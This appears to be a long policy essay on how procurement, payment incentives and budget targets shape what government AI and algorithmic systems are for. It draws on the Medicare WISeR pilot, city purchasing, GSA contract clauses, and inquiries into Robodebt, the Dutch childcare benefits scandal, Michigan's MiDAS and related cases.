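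CMS could test the effect of the payment rule with data it already collects. If the rule drives refusals, vendors should refuse expensive procedures more often than cheap ones backed by equally good evidence, and they should keep refusing too many requests after the technical problems are fixed. Refusals caused by confusion at the launch would instead affect cheap and expensive procedures alike and fade with time. Outsiders can't easily run this test. Two of the vendors referred reporters' questions about refusals to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

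CMS says WISeR is partly a test of the payment approach, but it pays vendors 25% of savings in every state and for every procedure. The pilot can therefore show whether prior authorization by these companies saves money, but it will be hard to tell from the results whether paying them for refusals is beneficial. Paying some vendors a share of savings and others a fixed fee for the same work would have been a clearer test.

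A share of savings would still appeal to officials. The CMS unit that runs the pilot exists to test ways of cutting costs while maintaining or improving quality. Under this formula, it owes a vendor nothing if there is nothing to refuse, so the vendor carries most of the financial risk. Think Global Health suggests that the design may also reflect the unit director Abe Sutton's earlier involvement in two health-care startups. His background is weak evidence of his reasons, and the formula would suit a cautious career official just as well.

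### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare already paid contingency fees to its recovery auditors, contractors who look for overpayments. The fee depends on how much of the overpaid money Medicare gets back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compares these auditors with the other reviewers in a footnote to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

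| Reviewer | When it reviews | What its pay depends on | Likely effect of a wrong decision against the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional contractor | Usually before or after payment; before treatment for a short list of services | The cost of the reviews | The doctor loses money, or the patient may miss care on the short list |
| Recovery auditor | After payment | The overpayments recovered | The doctor or hospital has to repay money |
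| WISeR vendor | Before treatment, or after treatment but before payment | Estimated spending averted by refusals | The patient may miss care, or the doctor goes unpaid |

Recovery auditors and WISeR vendors both earn more by deciding against the doctor or hospital, but their mistakes harm different parties. A recovery auditor reviews a $10,000 procedure after the patient has had it. If the auditor wrongly calls it unnecessary, the hospital loses $10,000 it had already received, so it has a reason to contest the decision and probably the lawyers to do so. If a WISeR vendor makes the same mistake before treatment, the patient may go without the procedure, and the doctor has less reason to contest the decision, having lost only a possible fee.

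The measure is also better for recovery auditors, because Medicare can count the money they recover but has to estimate what it would have spent on a procedure that never took place. But recovery auditors review claims after treatment, so they can't protect patients from useless operations. Reviewing before treatment makes a correct refusal more valuable and a wrong one more harmful, so it is more important that the vendor's pay depends on being right. Other ways of paying vendors might achieve this.

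### GAO's ruling and the fight in Congress

In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was legally a rule, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The government had argued that the notice was only guidance and did not change what Medicare covers or pays. GAO replied that the pilot in effect moves decisions from the regional contractors to the vendors, and that the vendors' technology and pay could change which claims Medicare approves. GAO did not find that vendors had refused necessary care. The law required it to consider the rule's potential effects, and GAO acknowledged that the actual effects were unclear.

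The ruling was about procedure, but opponents of the pilot soon tried to end it. In July the Senate voted 50–46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden to repeal it. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

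Hanson reports that the temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, and that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. A task force of House Democrats has recommended ending the pilot. The pilot inconveniences hospitals and doctors, whose associations can easily raise the complaints, or "fire alarms," that legislators rely on.

CMS may want to expand the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Some of these would need much faster decisions than a back injection does. For example, a patient who needs an air ambulance has no time to resubmit a request.

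## How purchasing decides what a government AI system is for

CMS specified exactly what it would pay its WISeR vendors for, but many public bodies buy AI without doing so. Law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies in 23 US states were using. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and a detailed account of how it was built. Most of the government bodies supplied no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would judge its success, though some may have had such records and failed to find or release them. If an agency buys a system without deciding on a goal, the vendor has in effect set one, because it had to choose something for the system to predict.

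### Policy choices inside a product

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) cites those records requests as part of its argument that the design of a machine-learning system settles policy questions, and that agencies buy such systems as if they were ordinary equipment.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A man named Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of it in sentencing. In 2017 the federal government advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." Wisconsin told its courts that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever discussed this choice, and they conclude that the state left the decision to the vendor.

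The choice of comparison group can change the sentence a judge gives. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of being arrested again, and the average is 20% for female offenders and 40% for all offenders. She looks risky compared with other women but fairly safe compared with all offenders. Wisconsin doesn't allow judges to use gender as a sentencing factor, so one would expect somebody in government to have decided which comparison was lawful.

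Designers' assumptions can also shape what a system treats as fraud. In 2002, the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery shops that served East African Muslims after its software for detecting food stamp fraud flagged large purchases made minutes apart and bills for round dollar amounts. The software's designers had assumed that honest shopping looks the same everywhere, but a reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations for these patterns. The women often shopped in groups of two or three, ordered meat by the dollar rather than the pound, and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze.

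US law normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, but it exempts contracts. Usually, only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. At the invented housing agency, a company that lost the fraud contract could therefore sue over how its bid was scored, while a tenant would have no way to object to the label.

The same law also exempts matters of agency management, so building a system in-house doesn't guarantee public debate either. The IRS has described its own predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback during development. When an agency buys a system, there is the further problem that its own staff may not know the system's goal. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, with expert reasoning and public involvement. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic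 State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that they don't ask for this with every technology purchase.

### From a sales demonstration to a goal

The housing agency can end up with a goal that nobody there chose. Its purchasing staff have never bought AI, so they ask a few companies for demonstrations. One product ranks claims by the chance of a recorded overpayment. The staff like it and write a specification that lists its features. A competing product that also finds tenants who were paid too little earns no extra points for it, and a product that predicts which accusations will survive an appeal doesn't meet the specification.

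The winning vendor has already trained its model for other agencies, with recorded overpayments as the label. It could retrain the model on appeal results, but that would take months and cost extra. Nobody has asked for it, so the vendor keeps recorded overpayments as the label.

The contract then needs an acceptance test, and the staff choose 95% accuracy because it sounds demanding. Suppose the vendor tests three versions on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. As before, stopping a fraud saves $3,000, each check costs $100, and a suspension costs an honest claimant $800.

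| Version | Frauds caught | Honest claimants flagged | Accuracy | Net gain to the public | Net gain if a suspension costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 95% | $0 | $0 |
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 95% | $20,000 | −$22,000 |
| Aggressive | 40 | 40 | 95% | $80,000 | −$88,000 |

All three versions meet the accuracy requirement, including the one that does nothing. The agency should want the aggressive version if a suspension leads to late fees, but the public would be better off with no tool if it leads to eviction. The requirement doesn't determine which version to use, so the vendor will choose, probably the one that looks best in the next demonstration.

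### What staff in seven cities could see and ask

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, studied how cities buy AI in practice. They interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most from IT or innovation departments, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

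A large purchase usually begins with a public request for proposals. In one city's system, evaluators gave each bidder between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. IT staff may also check that the software is secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's existing systems. These checks carry over from buying ordinary software, which reviewers often assume works as programmed. They seldom test whether the system's predictions are valid.

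A lot of AI reaches cities without even this much scrutiny. Employees can buy anything below a certain price with a government card, and one head of procurement explained that the limit exists to "triage risk" by dollar value. Price is a poor proxy for the harm an AI tool can do, though it makes sense for school buses. A caseworker can use a free chatbot to help decide whether a family keeps its benefits. An IT leader in another city said the city had little ability to control, or even see, what departments bought below the limit.

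Donations can avoid review too. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating it, and so may inherit a goal that suited that government. Vendors add AI features to software that cities bought years ago.

None of this is inevitable. One of the seven cities sends anything that involves a vendor through a central review, donations included.

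Johnson, Silva and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI through such side routes. Their interviews are good evidence that the routes exist and that staff worry about them, but nobody counted the purchases, so "most" is a guess. They found their first four cities through their own contacts, and large cities are over-represented. They did not interview vendors, who may have had better reasons for refusing than the staff remembered.

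According to the staff, vendors commonly declined to share training data, to tell cities whether they would train models on the cities' data, or to break down accuracy by demographic group, often citing intellectual property. When vendors did answer, the staff could not always use the answer. One privacy specialist's department asked for a model's R-squared, a measure of how well predictions fit the outcomes, and then didn't know what value would be good enough. Vendors also test their products on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare.

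In one successful case, a drone company disclosed where its system performed badly, and the city wrote its usage policy to avoid those places. In another city, a vendor told an official that basic performance figures were "proprietary". Her city required approval from an AI review before any purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. The power to refuse a purchase seems to have mattered more than knowing which questions to ask.

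Cities have less leverage over a vendor after they sign a contract. They had to sign before they could use a system that was behind a paywall, and three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract once harms appeared. Staff in one city wanted to know whether their gunshot detection system was still working well, but the vendor gave them no evaluations and no advice on how to do their own. They had to come up with their own measures of success for a product the city was already paying for.

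Replacing a vendor can be expensive, and this lock-in makes a bad objective harder to change. Suppose the housing agency learns that its label counts clerical errors as fraud, and that replacing the vendor would cost $400,000. The vendor can charge almost $400,000 to change the label. The agency will pay only if the change is worth that much to its own budget, which doesn't include honest tenants' losses. Some products are easier to drop. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but several employees could not switch off AI features in software their city depended on.

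### Whether contracts can carry the policy choices

An agency should be able to specify what a fraud model predicts, just as it can specify the size of a school bus. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, propose that agencies start with such contract terms. Purchasing officers can already require transparency, bias testing and validation without waiting for a legislature. They can tailor the terms to each use and update them as the technology changes. Vendors that meet a government's requirements may also find it easier to offer the same features to all their customers. Rowe and Prior (2022), in *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency*, also favour contracts and argue that they would be better for vendors too. David Rubenstein, a legal scholar, wrote on the blog Notice & Comment that procurement law is a "dangerous blind spot" for reformers but well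 suited to reducing the risks.

The housing agency's contract could define the label as overpayments that stand after appeal, require a test on randomly chosen claims, and let the agency move the threshold itself. These terms would prevent much of what went wrong in the example. Coglianese and Lampmann also want public input on the terms, so they disagree with Mulligan and Bamberger mostly about whether purchasing officers can handle these choices or whether the choices require the full procedure for making policy.

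The city interviews suggest that a new contract term doesn't affect a tool that an employee buys with a card, because the city accepts the vendor's terms of service as they are. Coglianese and Lampmann's argument is strongest for custom systems, their main subject, because those have a contract to negotiate. It also depends on the buyer choosing the right goal, since a bad goal can be written into a contract as reliably as a good one. Precise drafting, as in WISeR's payment formula, doesn't ensure that the goal is right.

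### Nearly free AI for federal agencies

In 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, made a series of "OneGov" agreements that offered agencies leading AI models for almost nothing. The offers began to run out in 2026, which made the agreements close to an experiment in price.

| Model | Introductory price | What came next |
|---|---|---|
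| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency, until September 30, 2026 | Half price, billed by use, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per user, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40% discount, billed by use |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, now until February 28, 2027 |

The terms come from three reports on the news site FedScoop: *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

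An official who wants $1 million for software has to explain what it is for, but hardly anyone will ask about software that costs $1. According to OpenAI, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026. If an agency has 10,000 of them and each uses $20 worth of the model a month at list price, the new half-price terms raise its bill from $1 a year to $1.2 million. The agency must then justify a tool that its staff have already built into their work, and the easiest figures to produce will be logins and hours saved. Wilkinson says agencies contend with "dependency on promotional pricing".

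There is a good argument for the cheap offers. They gave federal staff a year to find out what these models were useful for, whereas city employees had to sign contracts before they could try a product. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals require no minimum spending, and an agency can threaten to leave because three companies are competing. It is unclear how much of the adoption was due to price. Staff who have access to a tool may not use it, the administration was promoting AI anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar agencies that paid full price.

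GSA measures OneGov's success by how much money it saves. It reports savings of nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. If GSA calculates savings against list prices, much of this is money that agencies would never have spent.

Billing by use gives agencies a new incentive to limit how much a model reads. Vendors charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Suppose it costs 50 cents for a model to read a tenant's 200-page file and 5 cents to read the first 20 pages. Over a million claims, reading only the first 20 pages would save $450,000, but the model would miss a hospital letter on page 150 that explains why the tenant didn't reply. The system would then be trading accuracy for savings at a rate no one had discussed, though nobody would call this a change of objective. The bills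 are also hard to predict, according to the analyst firm Gartner, because vendors are not transparent about how they count tokens. That gives a budget office another reason to keep the reading short.

### Contract clauses on how a model behaves

A buyer of a general-purpose model has no label to specify, so the US government has tried to specify behaviour. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a White House budget office memo implements the order. GSA then drafted a standard clause adding these and other requirements to contracts, and took two rounds of public comments on it.

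Companies objected that they could not promise what the June 2026 draft required. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports on more than 75 comments. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The companies had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but their objections had merit, because a reseller can't retrain a model and there is no agreed test for neutrality.

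GSA gave way on much of this. It issued the clause as a change to its own purchasing rules that took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the new wording, which requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. GSA dropped a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". The government may still test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time.

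Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and thinks they reflect how unworkable the requirement was. But the executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, worries that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the clause leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the drafts did. The right to suspend a model at any time adds to that worry, because a vendor that can lose a customer overnight has a reason to train its model to please whoever makes that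 decision. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon sent its own purchasing officials guidance in support of the order.

Two other provisions may matter more for benefit claims. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The city employees could rarely achieve this. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. A model update could alter which tenants the housing agency flags even though nobody has changed the prompt. But the vendor can report only the changes it notices, and a company that tests its model on general questions probably won't notice that the model now handles rent claims differently.

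The clause puts nearly all of these duties on the contractor, and few of them concern what the agency asks for. Even a perfectly accurate and neutral model could have run the DOGE prompt on veterans' contracts. A contract's text also shows only what the government may demand. Nobody knows yet how hard a contractor must try for its efforts to count as "reasonable", or whether GSA will check.

The history of the clause weakens one part of Mulligan and Bamberger's case. GSA put purchasing terms out for public comment and changed them in response. Most commenters were companies, lawyers and advocacy groups, but the same is true of many ordinary regulations.

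### Benchmarks as the acceptance test

An agency choosing between general-purpose models will probably look at benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked whether these measure what a public body needs, using criteria drawn from theories of public administration and automation. By these criteria, a good benchmark would use meaningful, realistic tasks that connect into a whole process and come from public-sector work or work with the same legal demands. It would also report cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

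Experts validated a language model's judgements, and the model was then used to check 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. None met all the criteria. The biggest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the range of measures reported.

This is less serious than it sounds, because Rystrøm and colleagues described an ideal, deliberately ignoring whether anybody could afford to build it, and a buyer can combine several imperfect benchmarks. Some come close to the ideal on particular points, such as one that tests judicial decision-making. The gap in measures is more troubling. An agency that picks the model with the highest success rate repeats the housing agency's mistake with its 95% accuracy test, because the score doesn't show who is affected by the errors.

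An agency could instead test the models on its own old files. It would then have to decide which of its past decisions were correct, a choice it avoided when it accepted the vendor's label.

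## What inquiries found about systems that harmed the public

Rerunning the IRS's audit selection could not show why officials had chosen its goal, because evidence of motive comes from emails, drafts and testimony. Royal commissions, parliamentary inquiries and courts can force people to produce these, usually after a system has done a lot of damage. Published code and prompts show exactly what a system was set up to look for, even if nobody will explain why.

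### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients of owing it money. The scheme, now known as Robodebt, used a simple rule and no machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took the income a person's employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person didn't reply or couldn't disprove it, the department treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment, often with a 10% penalty.

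Australian law, however, bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income while she receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The rule spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the rule produces a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, even though she owes nothing. The rule would not have produced a false debt for someone who correctly declared a steady wage, but people on benefits often have irregular work.

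The pressure behind the scheme long predated it. *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a summary of research at the Australian National University, reports that governments had added new checks on welfare recipients in almost every annual budget for decades. Finance officials expected agencies to find savings each year and to offset any new spending. The Department of Human Services delivered benefits but did not make policy, so it couldn't save money by changing who qualified, only by becoming more efficient or stricter.

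The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that by 2014 the department's compliance staff were under increasing pressure to check more people, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. They proposed to review 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records from three financial years. In the proposal that went to cabinet, the estimated gross savings were A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per mismatch. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, starting with those most likely to involve a large overpayment, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's overview. At that rate, the new reviews would have taken about 43 years.

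The budget therefore set how much debt the scheme had to find before anybody knew how much there was. The objective was the value of the debts raised, and only a method that needed very little staff time could achieve it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) reached the same conclusion about the method, finding that the other departments that examined the proposal, especially the finance department, must have understood that only automatic averaging could produce the projected savings. This is unusually good evidence of cause because it connects a specific budget figure to a specific line of the rule.

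Officials also had early evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In the department's analysis in 2014, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. In a pilot in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. The scheme would use averages by default for people who did not respond. A manager stopped a written brief on the pilot from going to the head of the department, who may still have heard the results orally.

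In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised it that debts calculated by averaging income might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a minute which mentioned that legislation would be needed. That legislation would have retrospectively changed the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought that Parliament and the public would have resisted it. The version of the proposal that cabinet ministers approved a month later did not mention averaging and stated that how the department assessed income would not change.

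In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. It reported that about 80% of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. The real error rate was probably much higher, because the 80% included people about whom the department had established only that they hadn't replied. The invented housing agency made the same mistake when it recorded an overpayment for every unanswered letter.

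From early 2017 officials seem to have worked mainly to avoid blame. Staff at Social Services gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaging was not enough to prove a debt, but the Department of Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The department had hired the consultancy PwC to examine the scheme, and the Royal Commission concluded that its head stopped PwC from delivering a nearly finished report because it was damaging. The government gave up debts based solely on averaging only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the practice broke the law.

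Under Robodebt, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number affected at about 450,000 and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. The package of welfare measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Two mothers who took part in the court cases had lost their sons to suicide after the young men received debt notices.

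The latest settlement, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026, provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that the government paid in 2022. Roughly 125,000 people registered, for an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. In approving the settlement, Justice Jonathan Beach criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

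### What the two Australian commissions disagreed about

The Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined many of the same documents but reached different conclusions about who was responsible. The Royal Commission described public servants who went to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It also found that Scott Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison was minister for social services when cabinet approved the scheme, and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government has since released the chapter.

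The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services about averaging in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. It cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption. Morrison's proposal was one of 51 from a single portfolio that ministers had to consider in about six weeks, and ministers normally relied on the departments' assurance that legal questions had been settled. Every official who gave evidence on the point denied hearing Morrison ask for a way to avoid legislation.

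The commission listed several things that had contributed to Withnell's conduct, starting with the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. It also named the failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable and a senior manager's unreasonable pressure to deliver the measure on time and at the promised cost. Two of the scheme's designers honestly believed it was legal. Staff had long used averaging as a last resort when they couldn't find better information, and they saw no difference in principle between that and applying it automatically to anybody who didn't reply.

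The two accounts are largely compatible. Ignorance explains why somebody would propose the rule, and pressure for savings helps to explain why the people who could have corrected it didn't look harder. The accounts differ mostly on whether that pressure came as an instruction from a minister. The later investigation makes an instruction less likely, but officials can respond to a government's public promises without one. Morrison had announced in January 2015 that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

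### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's rule was the main cause of its false debts. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, but a harsh law and manual investigations also caused much of the harm.

Dutch parents can receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked later whether the family had qualified. For years, it reclaimed the whole benefit if parents couldn't prove they had paid their own share in full. Under this all-or-nothing approach, a family that received €10,000 towards childcare costs of €12,000, but could prove it had paid only €1,900 of its €2,000 share, would have owed the full €10,000.

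The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it a risk classification model. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. Politico journalist Heikkila describes a mother who first thought her tax bill was a mistake and spent nine years dealing with it.

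Fraud investigators also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agencies those parents used. A parent could lose their benefits this way without ever having had a high score. Neither removing citizenship from the model nor making it perfectly accurate would have helped that parent.

The financial pressure came in two forms. The coalition agreement of Mark Rutte's first government, formed in 2010, set a target of €180 million for tackling fraud in social security. Later, agencies that had lost money to budget cuts drew up "business cases" for fraud work, in which recovered overpayments were supposed to cover staff costs. A fraud team funded this way has to keep finding money to justify its existence. If the team costs €5 million a year and real fraud brings in only €3 million, it can shrink, admit failure or treat honest mistakes as fraud. All-or-nothing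 recovery makes the last option easy, because a small error can yield a large debt.

In 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee investigating the scandal concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. A broader inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), found that budget cuts and "perverse incentives have led to a hardening of fraud policy". It also found that ministers had failed to decide clearly where the cuts should fall and had left this to the agencies. Similarly, Australian finance officials demanded savings from an agency that had few ways to make them.

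But the first conclusion in the Dutch House of Representatives' full inquiry report is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. This is a serious rival to incentives as an explanation. How badly each family was harmed depended largely on how officials and judges interpreted the law, and the harm would have been just as large if the fraud team had had a guaranteed budget. The financial pressure had more to do with how many families the authority pursued, and the model had more to do with which ones were pursued.

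Politicians have since given the target more weight. In a motion put to the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, Van Baarle (2025) states that the €180 million target led to wrong incentives and had destructive consequences for the parents, and asks the government not to set such targets again. However, a motion is a political argument, and the target's existence alone does not show how many accusations resulted from it.

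A newer Dutch case suggests that machine learning isn't necessary for this kind of harm. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes how the agency that pays student grants looked for students who claimed the larger grant for living away from home while secretly living with their parents. Its risk profile was a set of fixed rules based on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Students with a migration background were more likely to fit the profile, although it did not include nationality. In November 2024 the government announced that it would pay back about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

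### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to MiDAS, a rule-based computer system that could issue fraud findings without an employee reviewing the case. When a claimant's record did not match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If no answer arrived within ten days, it recorded fraud, even though fraud requires intent to deceive. Claimants who sued the state also said that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, the shortcut that made Robodebt so inaccurate.

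Under state law, the penalty for fraud was usually four times the amount in dispute, plus repayment and 12% annual interest. Somebody accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 therefore owed $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's own work. The fund grew from about $3 million to about $155 million over a few years, and in 2016 legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

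When the agency later reviewed its findings, it found that 93% of the 22,427 automatic fraud findings in the first batch were wrong. A larger review in 2017 separated cases with human involvement from those without.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The system with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

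Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake. When an employee took part, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, about half the rate without one. This suggests that human review helped, unless the cases employees worked on were easier to begin with. But the error rate was still terrible, and employees used the same questionnaires and earnings records, so automation can't be the only explanation.

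Michigan's arrangement is close to the one in the threshold calculation, where an agency that keeps penalties can profit from accusing people it knows are innocent. But the evidence that the state built MiDAS to raise money is weaker than it looks. The fund's growth shows that false accusations were profitable; it does not show that anybody chose the rules for that reason. The agency also laid off about 400 employees, roughly a third of its staff, around the time the system started, and a wish to save on salaries would explain the automatic findings just as well.

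The lawsuits did little to settle whether the state had a revenue motive. They were mainly about whether it had denied people a fair process and whether those people could claim damages. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Judges could decide both issues without finding out what officials had hoped to gain. A budget forecast that counted on the penalties could show a revenue motive, as could an email arguing against better notices because they would bring in less money. Such a forecast exists for Robodebt.

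### Immigration detention, veterans' contracts and aged care

The link between a political decision and a system's behaviour is sometimes much more direct. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring tool to help decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. The tool applied set rules to a person's record to rate their danger to the public and their risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release. In January 2017 President Trump ordered an end to what the administration called "catch and release". That year, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and a spokesman confirmed the change to Reuters.

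ICE kept the risk ratings, but a low rating could no longer produce a recommendation to release someone. Records from a later lawsuit show that ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% from mid-2017 to 2019. Officers could still release people without the tool's recommendation, and they were also under the president's order, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the tool. The motive is much clearer than in Michigan because the change to the tool followed the order.

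The language-model tool that reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs also followed a presidential order, and ProPublica published the tool's instructions. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued roughly 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. ProPublica identified at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. It could not establish that the tool had led to the cancellations.

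Much of this looks like haste and inexperience. The engineer who wrote the script had no background in health care or government, and agreed that it had made mistakes. But inexperience doesn't easily explain why every correction in the prompts pushed the model to flag more. A careless team that wanted the right answer would presumably also have noticed a few cases the model had wrongly flagged.

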